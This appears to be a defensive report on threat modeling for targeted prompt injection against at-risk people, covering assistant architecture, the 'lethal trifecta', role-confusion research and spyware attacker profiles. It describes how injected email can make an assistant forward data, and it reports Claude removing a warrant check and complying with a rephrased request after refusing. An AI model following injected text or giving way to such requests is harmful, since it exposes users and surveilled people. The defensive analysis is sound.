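# Threat modeling for targeted prompt injection against journalists, activists and officials

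## AI assistants, prompt injection and threat models

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker places instructions in something the software will read, such as an email, a shared document or a web page, and the software follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker needs no access to the victim's account or device. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into breaking its own rules. Willison coined the term "prompt injection", naming it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

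Governments and the surveillance companies they hire have spent years attacking the phones and accounts of journalists, activists and officials. Many of these people can now connect an AI assistant to their email and files. The added risk depends first on how the assistant assembles the text it works from.

### What goes into an assistant's input

An AI assistant is a product that uses a language model to answer a user, and it may also read the user's mail, files, calendar or web pages and act for them. Examples include ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside programs such as Word and PowerPoint. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fooling a chatbot into breaking its rules is easier than you think*, a newsletter for journalists, distinguishes dedicated apps from assistants embedded in other software and from "agentic" tools that control a browser or operating system. It also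 warns that services people already use keep adding AI features, so a reporter may have an assistant attached to a mailbox without having sought one.

The language model in an AI assistant cannot open a mailbox by itself. It receives input and returns text, and the surrounding software selects the input. According to Microsoft's architecture guide for Copilot, when a user types a request, Copilot looks up related emails, chats and documents through Microsoft Graph, the company's gateway to a customer's data. It adds what it finds to the request, a step known as grounding. The expanded request then goes to the language model, and the response comes back to the app. Grounding can also draw on the open web and any files the user attaches, according to Microsoft's help pages.

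Copilot can open only what its user has permission to open. This keeps one employee out of another's files but does little against prompt injection, because an attacker whose instructions Copilot follows acts with the user's own permissions.

A connector lets an assistant read from or act in another service, such as email or cloud storage. OpenAI calls its connectors apps, and *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes them for services including Google Drive, Slack and Gmail. Some apps only search and summarize, while others can create or change things. The user chooses how often ChatGPT asks for permission to read or act, and can let some apps run every supported action without asking again. Requiring permission more often does not reduce what an app can access; to remove that access, the user has to disconnect the app. Some users can also set up tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives,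 so a stranger's email can trigger the assistant while the user is away. The user can limit the task to certain senders or subjects, and it pauses if an action needs approval.

Assistant memory is information an assistant keeps from one conversation and uses in later ones. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved notes, stored files and, in some plans and regions, connected apps such as Gmail. Information from an email can therefore shape a conversation weeks later. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and disconnecting Gmail does not delete saved memories, as OpenAI notes in its guide to Google apps.

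### From a request to a summary

Suppose a reporter has connected a mailbox to an assistant and asks it to summarize the morning's unread mail. No attacker is involved.

1. The reporter types the request.
2. The product adds its own standing instructions and whatever relevant details it has stored, for instance that the reporter covers defense contracts and likes short summaries.
3. The connector fetches the unread messages. Outside text enters here. An editor wrote one of the messages, a mailing list sent another, and a person the reporter has never met wrote the third.
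4. The product joins all of this into one long text and passes it to the model.
5. The model produces a summary, and the product displays it. If the model first asks to open an attachment or follow a link, the contents go back into the text, and outside words enter a second time.

The third step makes the summary possible, but it also lets anyone who knows the reporter's address put text into the model's input. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical attack. A user asks for the main points of their unread mail, one message directs the assistant to forward tax documents to an outside address, and the assistant does so. Calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and social media posts could all carry such instructions. The user only asked for a summary, so they made no mistake that ordinary security training would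 catch.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell the two apart

SQL injection is a similar attack on databases, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly built site runs them. Programmers can prevent it by sending the form's contents to the database separately from the command, so that the database cannot run them, whatever they contain. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why this fix does not carry over to language models. A model turns its whole input into tokens, which are short fragments of text, and predicts the next one. At that level, the reporter's request and the stranger's email are the same kind of thing. The research paper *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) similarly points out that sources deserving very different levels of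 trust end up in one sequence, all of which is processed by the same layers of the network.

Developers try to separate the user's instructions from other text by labeling each part of the input as the user's words or as material from a tool, and by training models to give the user's words priority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how those labels affect a model's internal activity. The researchers recorded this activity as the model processed identical passages under different labels, and trained simple classifiers to predict the label from it. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When applied to injected text, the classifiers assigned it to the role it imitated, despite its actual label. This means that the model internally represents a web page command written like a user's request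 much as it would a real one.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time where the classifiers measured the least confusion and 70 percent where they measured the most. Together with the experiment on labels, this correlation makes a good case that the fault lies in how models represent who is speaking, though it would not establish the cause alone. That fault would also explain why some defenses do well on standard tests and then fail against a persistent human. A model can resist an injection because it represents the text as coming from outside, or because the text resembles attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues argue that current defenses rely on resemblance, which is a poor way to recognize new attacks.

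David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its own. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats labels and written warnings as good practice but not as a hard security boundary. OpenAI concedes in its post on Atlas, its AI browser, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". But in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the company reports that newer models resist the crude injections that worked on early ones, and it expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the separation of instructions from data as an open research problem, "if attainable", and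 notes that even an assistant that obeyed no outside instruction could still act on a false detail in a hostile document.

An injection in the input does not always lead to a successful attack, because the model may ignore it. But these systems do not respond identically every time, so the same message can fail on one run and work on the next. An assistant that ignores an injection once is not guaranteed to ignore it again.

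### Three conditions that are dangerous together

The harm from a successful injection depends on what the assistant can reach. Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that strangers control
- a way to send data out

The theft fails if any one of the three conditions is missing. An assistant that reads strangers' web pages but has no access to private data cannot leak any. If it reads only the user's own notes, the attacker has no way to insert instructions. If it has private data and reads strangers' pages but cannot send data out, it may follow the hostile instruction, but the attacker receives nothing.

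A single mailbox connector can supply all three, since a mailbox holds private messages, accepts mail from anyone and, if the assistant has permission to send, delivers mail to anyone. The outgoing route is the easiest to overlook. Willison counts loading an image from a website or showing the user a link to click as outgoing routes, because any request to an outside server can carry information with it. An assistant that has never been allowed to send email may therefore still leak data.

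Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers reported data theft through prompt injection between 2023 and mid-2025. He notes that the makers promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. This stops the theft, but the model remains as likely as before to follow instructions in a stranger's text.

Some harms don't need all three conditions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives an example in which hostile text in an apartment listing leads an assistant to recommend that apartment whatever the user asked for. A similar attack on a reporter could make an assistant misdescribe a document or leave a message out of a summary, without sending any private data out of the mailbox.

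### Four questions that make a threat model

A threat model is a structured way to decide which dangers deserve a particular person's effort. *Your Security Plan*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights nonprofit, builds one from six questions: what to protect, from whom, how bad failure would be, how likely it is, how much trouble the person is willing to take, and who their allies are. Four questions suit AI assistants better. They combine some of EFF's and include a separate question about the attacker's route, because prompt injection is a new route to things attackers already wanted.

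| Question | What it covers | The reporter's inbox |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protecting? | Information, accounts and the people who depend on them | Drafts, the names of sources, the account itself |
| From whom? | Anyone with both a motive and the means | A ministry under investigation, or a company it hires |
| By what routes? | Each way in for the attacker and each way out for the data | An email the assistant reads; also phishing and spyware, which need no assistant |
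| At what cost? | The harm if an attack succeeds, against the money, time and convenience that prevention takes | An exposed source, against giving up email summaries |

An analyst can estimate likelihood from the second and third rows together. EFF gives the example of a phone company, which can see all of its customers' call records but is unlikely to publish them. Risk is low when an attacker lacks either a motive or a workable route, and an attacker with several routes will probably take the easiest. The answer to the last row depends on the person. EFF points out that a lawyer on a national security case will put up with inconvenience that would make no sense for someone emailing cat videos to relatives.

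### What changes when the attacker has picked the target

An ordinary user is most likely to encounter a hostile instruction by accident, because someone posted it publicly or mailed it to thousands of people. An at-risk user is someone a capable attacker is likely to target individually because of their work, views or office. Apple warns customers who appear to be targets of mercenary spyware, the surveillance software that companies sell to governments. It says the attackers spend millions of dollars to reach a very small number of people, chosen "because of who they are or what they do". These people often include journalists, activists, politicians and diplomats. Apple has sent these warnings to people in more than 150 countries, but stresses that the vast majority of its customers will never be targets.

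An attacker who targets one person has reason to study that person. New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, tells high-profile people that attackers look for wherever they keep valuable information, take the easiest way in and ignore the line between work and private life. The British NCSC's *Cyber security high risk individuals* similarly warns that personal accounts may look like an easier target. An assistant connected to a private mailbox therefore belongs in the threat model even if the newsroom's own systems are secure. Research on the target may also make the injection itself more effective. OpenAI reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible pretexts, and an attacker who knows what the target is working on can more easily write a plausible one.

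The attacker can also keep trying. Willison mentions vendors who advertise that their products catch 95 percent of injection attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5 percent, twenty attempts give the attacker about a 64 percent chance. Real attempts are not independent. A filter that catches a message once will probably catch it again, but an attacker who learns from each failure improves the odds. Failures can also expose the attacker, which is why David C recommends that organizations log them. Still, an average success rate across millions of users is a poor guide to the risk for one person whom an attacker targets repeatedly.

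Finally, an attacker may target an at-risk user to reach someone else, so a successful attack can harm people who never used the assistant. A reporter's mailbox contains messages from sources, who had no say in whether an assistant reads them. Computer Weekly reported in 2026 that state-backed hackers had gone after this kind of correspondence by tricking people into linking their messaging accounts to a device the hackers controlled, which exposes both sides of every conversation. EFF's *Security Planning (Threat Modeling)* (2025) advises people to agree with those around them on what information to trust each other with.

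### Grades of evidence and limits on detail

Evidence about this threat varies in strength, so three grades describe the evidence for each attack. An attack is *observed* if someone has found it in use against real victims, *demonstrated* if researchers have shown it in a published test, and *inferred* if the case for it rests on reasoning from similar attacks. The grades do not measure how likely or harmful an attack is.

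MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems run by the US nonprofit MITRE, uses a comparable scale. Its *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. "Realized" corresponds to "observed", and the two lower levels both count as "demonstrated". "Inferred" has no counterpart in ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced that defenders can now filter the catalog by these levels.

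Mercenary spyware has been observed in use against journalists. Prompt injection by email has been demonstrated in tests, where an email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI worked in half of the runs. Investigators have not yet documented a government that buys spyware also sending such an email to a particular reporter's assistant, so that threat is still inferred.

To judge a flaw, a defender needs to know what the attacker could send, what the user had to do, what the user lost and whether the company fixed it. The accounts in the following sections keep to those facts. They omit the wording of injections, the methods of hiding them and any steps for repeating an attack, because these details would help attackers more than their targets. Apple similarly will not explain what triggers its warnings, because the explanation could help spyware makers avoid detection.

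## Profiling the attackers from the forensic record

The best public evidence about the people who attack journalists, activists and officials comes from investigators who examined victims' phones and published their findings. The phone cases below show whom governments chose to attack, what they were after and what means they had, though none involved AI assistants. An attacker who turns from phones to assistants will probably keep the same targets and budget.

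### How investigators establish a case

Most cases begin with a threat notification, a company's warning to a user that a government-backed or mercenary attacker appears to have targeted them. On April 29, 2025, Apple sent such warnings to a group of iPhone users that included Ciro Pellegrino, who heads the Naples newsroom of the Italian site Fanpage.it, and a prominent European journalist who has chosen to stay anonymous. Both journalists asked for help from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught*, published that June, concludes with high confidence that both were targeted with Graphite, spyware made by Paragon Solutions.

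Apple's warning is good evidence by itself. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) advises anyone who receives one to presume that the phone is infected. But the warnings to the two journalists did not name the spyware, and a warning does not establish that an attack succeeded. It may also arrive late, because companies send these notices in batches, often months after the attack. People who receive no warning have little evidence either way. John Scott-Railton, a senior researcher at Citizen Lab, says in European Western Balkans' *Surveillance scandal in Serbia* (2026) that ordinary users cannot reliably check their own phones for this kind of spyware.

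The owner then has to consent to both the analysis and its publication. The anonymous reporter allowed Citizen Lab to publish technical findings without their name. In the Serbian student's case, the researchers also withheld the exact dates of infection. Public accounts therefore leave out some of what the investigators know.

With consent, analysts examine the phone's logs and leftover files. Scott-Railton distinguishes general signs of a break-in from signs tied to a particular family of spyware. The anonymous reporter's phone had contacted one server repeatedly in January and early February 2025. During that period, the server matched a fingerprint Citizen Lab had already published for recognizing Graphite servers, which tied the phone to Paragon's spyware.

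The logs also contained an iMessage account that the attacker had used for a zero-click attack, which succeeds without any action by the target. Pellegrino's logs contained the same account. Each customer of a mercenary spyware company normally has its own infrastructure, so Citizen Lab concluded that a single customer had targeted both journalists.

Citizen Lab calls a person "targeted" if an operator selected them for infection, and "infected" only if forensic evidence confirms that the spyware got in. The Serbian digital-rights group SHARE Foundation counted at least 14 targets in *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* (2026). Twelve had received warnings, and Citizen Lab confirmed Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, on one of their phones. The other eleven were presumed infected. SHARE found a different program, NoviSpy, on two more phones. The Associated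 Press later reported that at least 14 people had infected phones, in ABC News' *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says* (2026), although eleven of those infections were unconfirmed.

Analysts also state their confidence in words, not percentages. Citizen Lab's *Spyware Targeting Against Serbian Civil Society* (2023) presents a weaker finding. Attackers had tried to break into two phones about a minute apart through Apple's smart-home software. Citizen Lab confirmed the attempts and noted that several Pegasus attacks had used the same route, but it had too few traces to name the spyware.

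### Why naming the customer is harder

Investigators who find Pegasus on a phone can identify the seller of the spyware from that finding, but not the government that used it. They treat the government's identity as a separate question with its own level of confidence.

Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek journalist and former member of the European Parliament, sat on the parliament's PEGA committee, which investigated Pegasus and similar spyware. Citizen Lab's *Espionage Against the European Parliament* (2026) found with high confidence that Pegasus infected his iPhone around October 21, 2022, and again on March 6 and 7, 2023. Citizen Lab found no sign that the Greek government was responsible, and knows of no report that it ever bought Pegasus. The government was an obvious suspect because it was already embroiled in a scandal over another spyware product, Predator.

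An email address involved in the first infection also appeared in a campaign against Russian- and Belarusian-speaking journalists and activists living in Europe. The researchers believe that each such address belonged to one operator, which would make the same operator responsible for both. The phone also appears to have been infected in both Greece and Belgium, which suggests a customer whose license covered several EU countries. Citizen Lab does not name a government, and it cannot tell whether the same operator carried out the second infection.

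The Italian case remains unresolved despite state investigations. A parliamentary committee acknowledged that the government had used Graphite against two activists, Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, but could not determine who had targeted Francesco Cancellato, Pellegrino's editor at Fanpage.it. A foreign government could be responsible, since Paragon's contracts do not place Italian phone numbers off limits, according to a passage from the committee's report quoted in Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025). In March 2026, Italian prosecutors confirmed that Cancellato's phone had been hacked. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Italian hacking scandal exposes the myth of ‘ethical spyware’*, they dated his case and two others to the early hours of the same night in December 2024, perhaps as part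 of one campaign. The prosecutors found no evidence linking the attack on him to Italy's domestic intelligence agency.

The attacker usually holds the best evidence. Scott-Railton points out that, by NSO's own account, Pegasus keeps logs of every use at the customer's site. An investigator would need those logs to prove who ordered an attack, but the agency that holds them may be the suspect. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) describes victims in five European countries who faced state secrecy and obstructed investigations. The Greek journalist Thanasis Koukakis waited almost five years for a ruling that acknowledged the Predator attack on him. In February 2026 a court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, the company that sold Predator.

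A defender doesn't need to know the attacker's name for most purposes. "A government customer able to infect phones in several EU countries, with an interest in exiles and in a parliamentary inquiry" is a usable profile. Guessing which country's government it is adds little, and a wrong guess could lead someone to feel safe after crossing a border.

### Four kinds of attacker

A useful profile covers the attacker's budget, what the law lets them compel, whether they can get hold of the target's devices, and what they want. The categories below overlap, and one government may use all of them against the same person.

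| Attacker | Resources | Legal power | Physical access | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government customer of a spyware vendor | Purchased attacks, within the limits of a license | Varies at home; usually none abroad | Not needed | Private messages, documents and conversations of selected people |
| State espionage service | Its own operators, tools and time | Usually none over people abroad | Seldom available | Military and diplomatic secrets, exile politics |
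| Police or domestic security service | Extraction tools and locally made spyware | Arrest, questioning, confiscation | During detention | Evidence for a prosecution, names of associates |
| Contractor | Small teams, increasingly helped by AI | None of its own | Seldom available | Whatever the client pays for |

#### Government customers of spyware vendors

These attackers buy tools that few could build. In the Serbian student's case, a zero-click attack through iMessage gave the operator complete access to the phone, including encrypted messages, the camera and the microphone. Such attacks lose their value once Apple fixes the flaw they exploit, but customers do not always need the newest one. Kouloglou's phone was infected twice, almost five months apart, probably with the same attack, and it was running the same old version of iOS both times.

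The choice of targets follows politics closely. In October 2026, days before a Serbian election, Citizen Lab announced with high confidence that Pegasus had infected the phone of Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the student protests. Rade Bajić, a prosecutor who had investigated official corruption, had received an Apple warning, and analysis of his phone was still under way. Kouloglou's phone was first infected while his committee was exchanging drafts of its spyware report by text message and email, ten days before a visit to Cyprus and Greece. On the day of the infection, Koukakis, a victim of a separate spyware scandal who had testified to the committee, visited him in the hospital, and an operator listening through the phone could have heard their conversation.

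NSO says it sells to government agencies to fight serious crime and terrorism. The legal limits on those agencies are a poor predictor of what they will do. SHARE considers the use of such spyware a crime in Serbia, and ThePrint quotes Toskic Cvetinovic, who said a reasoned court decision is required and knew of none. Serbian authorities have denied responsibility for earlier attacks. Since NSO sells Pegasus only to states, a state almost certainly attacked the student and Đokić, but the published forensic evidence does not establish which one.

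#### State espionage services

An espionage service runs its own operations and can pursue a target for months. The fullest recent account of such an operation comes from Anthropic, an AI company that can see how people use its model, Claude. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, and whose activity is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic's investigators identified more than 20 target organizations, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and drone manufacturers. The group also pursued individuals connected to US foreign policy, and took mail from at least eight organizations.

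The same group set up AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until it went undetected. Defenders have traditionally made spying harder by detecting spies' tools and forcing them to write new ones, but replacing those tools now takes less effort. Anthropic also warns that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that once required skilled teams. This weakens the case for attributing an attack to a state mainly because it was well made.

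Exiles are also frequent targets. A hacking group called COLDRIVER, which Citizen Lab links to Russia's security service, the FSB, sent an attachment to the Russian lawyer Anastasiya Burakova after she had become a leading figure in an anti-war group, but she did not open it. In another campaign, lasting several years, an attacker used custom Windows malware against Azerbaijani civil society. Citizen Lab considers the attacker most likely part of the Azerbaijani government or linked to it.

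#### Police and security services that seize devices

A police force without access to zero-click attacks may still get everything on a phone, because it can arrest the owner and seize the phone. Russian security officers took the activist Andrey Pivovarov off a plane in St. Petersburg on May 31, 2021, and investigators confiscated his iPhone and MacBook. He did not give them his passwords. Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite* (2026) reports a record of a USB connection on June 17, while the iPhone was in custody. The identifier in that record belonged to equipment from Cellebrite, an Israeli company that sells tools for extracting data from phones.

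Attribution is unusually firm here because Pivovarov also received a report by the Russian interior ministry's own forensic experts during his prosecution. It confirms that they used Cellebrite and documents their searches for Open Russia, the organization he had led, and for people around him, including his partner and Burakova, then a lawyer at Open Russia. COLDRIVER later targeted Burakova. Citizen Lab considers it possible that data from Pivovarov's phone helped COLDRIVER choose her, but has not established a link.

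The officers could not get past the MacBook's encryption, but they did get into the iPhone. Cellebrite had canceled its Russian contracts three months earlier, but its older equipment kept working without updates. Cellebrite calls this use unauthorized and says the old hardware would not work on modern devices, so the cancellation may eventually have made a difference, though too late for Pivovarov. Police in other countries use the same tools. Citizen Lab's *Cellebrite* page also covers Boniface Mwangi, a Kenyan opposition figure whose Samsung phone showed traces of Cellebrite from his time in custody in 2025.

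Police can also return a phone with spyware on it. In one of the two Serbian NoviSpy cases, police confiscated a student's phone when they brought him in for questioning, and Amnesty International confirmed that the phone was infected. The second case came to light after a television channel disclosed private messages from that phone live on air. The new version of NoviSpy requires physical access to install, which suggests that whoever had custody of the phone was responsible. The evidence about the original version in 2024 was stronger, because the spyware sent stolen data to a server whose address belonged to Serbia's Security Information Agency, and the attackers had installed it with the help of Cellebrite equipment donated by Norway.

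Prompt injection offers this attacker comparatively little, because someone holding an unlocked phone can open the assistant and read the conversations or ask it questions.

#### Contractors

Contractors let a government agency operate beyond its own staff and skills, and they make the agency harder to identify. They have no police powers and usually no political aims of their own. Citizen Lab, working with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, identified two separate China-aligned groups that targeted and impersonated journalists and civil society. The researchers describe a wider shift in China toward using private contractors for state-sponsored attacks.

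Anthropic's confidence levels show how hard it is to tell a contractor from an agency. One operation it investigated tracked Uyghurs in Syria and planned a campaign against Uyghur journalists abroad. The user had drafted bids and brochures for government clients, which suggests a business, but Anthropic has only low confidence that a contractor was responsible. It has medium confidence that a contractor was responsible for a second operation, which wrote briefings on dissidents for Chinese officials.

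Contractors can also sell one system to several customers. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account being used to build a platform that would sort social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning. Anthropic links the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean vendor. A brochure journalists had found years earlier advertised a broader service that included fake accounts, phishing and the compromise of devices. Anthropic caught the project in its pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used these additional capabilities on real targets.

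### What AI does to the cost of studying a target

Learning enough about one person to write them a convincing message used to require analysts who knew the right languages and had plenty of time. Anthropic's September report describes several cases from the first seven months of 2026 in which Claude did part of this work.

In Mali, a single consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to design a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards across all three national mobile operators. The system can produce a dossier on any phone number, and Claude removed the warrant check from that component at the consultant's request. A language model running on local computers generates the dossiers, so banning the consultant's account did not shut the system down.

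The Chinese cases are closer to preparing a targeted message. One operator compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong members, with birth dates, immigration dates, social media accounts and anything that might serve as leverage. Anthropic believes a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month, work that once required many teams of analysts. A local state security bureau asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and wrote a manual to help colleagues use Claude the same way. In a related case, Claude refused one request but complied when the user rephrased it, producing guidance that named ten private citizens for police "control".

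In Iran, a unit that Anthropic associates with paramilitary and domestic security agencies analyzed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The organization behind the unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Another operation, which Anthropic attributes with high confidence to United Arab Emirates government officials, assembled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists.

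Some attackers faced a language barrier, but such barriers no longer protect targets much. The user who tracked Uyghurs in Syria spoke no Arabic. Claude drafted his messages in the local dialect, translated the replies as they came in and checked the deception for mistakes. He also had Claude search material from more than 100 WhatsApp groups for people who might be vulnerable because of money troubles or relatives still in Xinjiang.

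Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Axios for its article *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. That seems right about communities, since these states are mostly watching the ones they have long pursued. But faster research should let an attacker target lower-priority people within those communities, such as junior reporters and volunteers who never justified a week of an analyst's time.

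The effect should also differ between kinds of attack. A zero-click attack on a phone is so expensive that saving a few days of research hardly changes the total. An email carrying a prompt injection costs almost nothing to send, so research may account for most of the expense of aiming it at one person. If so, AI lowers the cost of targeted injection by a much larger proportion than the cost of mercenary spyware. This is an inference, because Anthropic gives no prices and none of these surveillance cases shows a government using its files to attack a target's assistant.

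Banning accounts slows such work but does not end it. Klein has seen users move to openly available models once Anthropic's safeguards became too much trouble. Anthropic can describe only what people do with Claude, and it selected these cases because they were notable. An agency that has always used a local model would not appear in its report.

### Biases in the record

The phone cases are also a selective sample, so a profile built from them has the same gaps. A case usually enters the record only if the victim suspects something, finds an expert and agrees to publication. Kouloglou's phone received three warnings from Apple between March 2023 and April 2024, but he did not remember any of them. He told CyberScoop that he had run security tests on his phone before joining the committee and did not expect anyone to dare attack a member. He contacted Citizen Lab only in May 2026, more than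 three years after the second infection. Nobody knows how many other committee members had infected phones, because most have not said whether their phones were checked.

Pivovarov was in custody from May 2021 until a prisoner exchange in August 2024, and met the researchers only the following year, at a conference in Berlin. Activists who are still in prison, or have never heard of Citizen Lab, are likely to be missing from the public cases. Scott-Railton compares spyware warnings to ants in a kitchen, where seeing one means many more are hiding. He may well be right, but the comparison doesn't provide an estimate of how many cases are hidden.

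Some devices also preserve less evidence than others, so a clean result on them means less. Android logs are patchy and soon overwritten, and Paragon's operators try to delete their traces. Citizen Lab could not confirm an infection when it searched Cancellato's Android phone in 2025, but Italian prosecutors confirmed the hack in March 2026, according to Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026). Traces can also mislead. Pivovarov's MacBook recorded a successful login on the day the Russian officers were trying to get in, but the researchers worked out that the login had happened in 2024, after his release, when the computer restarted with the wrong date because its battery had drained.

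Investigators are also better at finding products they already know. Citizen Lab has followed Pegasus for ten years and can check a phone against a long list of earlier signs. When the spyware is unfamiliar, the lab may find an intrusion but be unable to attribute it. Its researchers confirmed, for example, that spyware had targeted the phone of David Yambio, an activist close to several of the Italian targets, but could not say whose it was. Biselli (2026) reports in *Der Angriff auf uns ist Teil eines Angriffs auf die Demokratie* that in November 2026 analysts similarly found advanced spyware on the phone of Giorgia Linardi, a spokesperson for the sea-rescue organization Sea-Watch. It was apparently not a program known from earlier attacks on sea-rescue activists. The makers of the new NoviSpy had rebuilt it to avoid detection.

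For these reasons, the number of public cases is a poor measure of how common each attacker is. Pegasus appears often partly because people know how to look for it, and Serbia partly because SHARE, Amnesty International and Citizen Lab all work on cases there. A confirmed case shows that a kind of attacker has a certain ability and is willing to use it on a certain kind of person. A lack of cases in a country or against a profession is much weaker evidence of safety, and weaker still for attacks on assistants, which may leave no trace on the phone for these methods to find.

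## How targets were approached and how access was kept

Published investigations also describe how attackers reached their targets. Some wrote to a target for weeks and persuaded them to grant access. Others infected a device while its owner was reading a web page, or through a network the device's traffic had to cross. Attackers who wrote to people relied heavily on a lure, which is the message, person or pretext that gets a target to engage with hostile content. Lures mattered much less when attackers infected devices silently.

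The cases also differ in persistence, the attacker's ability to keep access after first gaining it. Some attackers relied on software on the device, and others on lasting access to the account. An attacker with account access can keep reading mail after the target has cleaned or replaced the phone.

### Impersonation and patient correspondence

*Same Sea, New Phish* (Scott-Railton, Brown and Marczak, 2025) describes an email that Keir Giles, an expert on the Russian military at the policy institute Chatham House, received on May 22, 2025 from someone claiming to be "Claudie S. Weber" of the US State Department. The email invited Giles to a consultation, a kind of invitation he often received, and was copied to four addresses at the department's real domain. Giles could reasonably expect one of Weber's apparent colleagues to object if something was wrong. The researchers found no evidence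 that Weber exists and think the attacker invented the addresses.

Giles replied that the date might not suit him. The attacker did not press him, but suggested he register on the department's guest platform for future meetings. Giles followed instructions in a PDF with official-looking markings and a revision history, and created an app-specific password, which lets an older mail program into an account without the usual second login step. He thought he was gaining access to a government system, but the password gave the attacker full access to his account.

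The attacker corresponded with Giles for several weeks, over more than ten exchanges. When Giles got the procedure to work only on a separate account, the attacker offered help from an "IT team" and asked for screenshots from his work and personal accounts. Giles eventually gave the attacker passwords for several accounts.

Ordinary security advice would not have helped Giles much, because the PDF contained no malware, the English was fluent, and he created the passwords in Google's real settings. Scott-Railton and colleagues suspect a language model helped write the emails, which were correct but somewhat generic. Giles said the unhurried pace made the story more believable.

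Google detected the attack, locked the accounts and disabled the attacker's address. Giles expects the attacker to release selected parts of the stolen material, some of it altered, and the researchers think this is likely. Google Threat Intelligence Group attributes the operation to a Russian state-backed group, which it saw also target prominent academics and critics of Russia from at least April to early June 2025.

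Groups linked to China also write to policy specialists. In October 2026 the security company Proofpoint reported approaches to US experts on AI policy. Proofpoint had described a similar campaign in 2025. Those emails appeared to come from the chair of the House select committee on China and asked trade and foreign policy specialists to comment on draft sanctions legislation. Opening the file displayed a document and gave the attackers remote access to the computer. The Wall Street Journal reported that the impersonation came to light after committee staff received puzzled questions about the emails.

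The lure can also be useful software. In March 2025, attackers sent senior members of the World Uyghur Congress, an exile organization, a copy of a Uyghur-language word processor to which they had added surveillance software. A developer whom the community trusted had written the original. Google had warned some of the recipients that government-backed attackers were targeting their accounts. The malware was fairly ordinary, but Citizen Lab called its delivery highly customized and noted that attackers have repeatedly turned software meant to preserve a threatened culture against the people who use it.

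### Silent delivery

Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* concludes with high confidence that online advertisements infected devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera with spyware from Candiru, an Israeli vendor now operating as Integrity Labs. The targets did not have to answer or click on anything. The researchers call the technique AdFection, and they provide the first technical proof that targeted ads have delivered zero-click mercenary spyware to real victims.

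Online advertising can already single people out. When a page or app has room for a targeted ad, an automated auction sends information about the viewer and their device to possible buyers. The Israeli company Discover-Tech took part in these auctions on behalf of spyware firms. *Inside the Spyware Pipeline Hidden in Online Advertising* (Kaňuchová, 2026) reports that Discover-Tech's platform let a customer select an individual using the identifiers advertisers rely on. When one of the company's ads loaded, its server checked whether the viewer was a target. Most viewers received an empty response, so the companies carrying the ads never handled the malicious code.

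Published accounts disagree about how many devices were infected. Kaňuchová writes that attackers targeted at least 45 Al Jazeera devices in 2024 and 2025, and the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Israeli ad-tech firm enables spyware targeting* (2026) also uses the word "targeting". Smalley's *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (2026) reports that online ads infected devices used by at least 45 journalists. "Targeted" is the safer word because it doesn't imply that every infection succeeded. Smalley also reports that the operator of an infected device could record calls, turn on the microphone and copy messages and emails.

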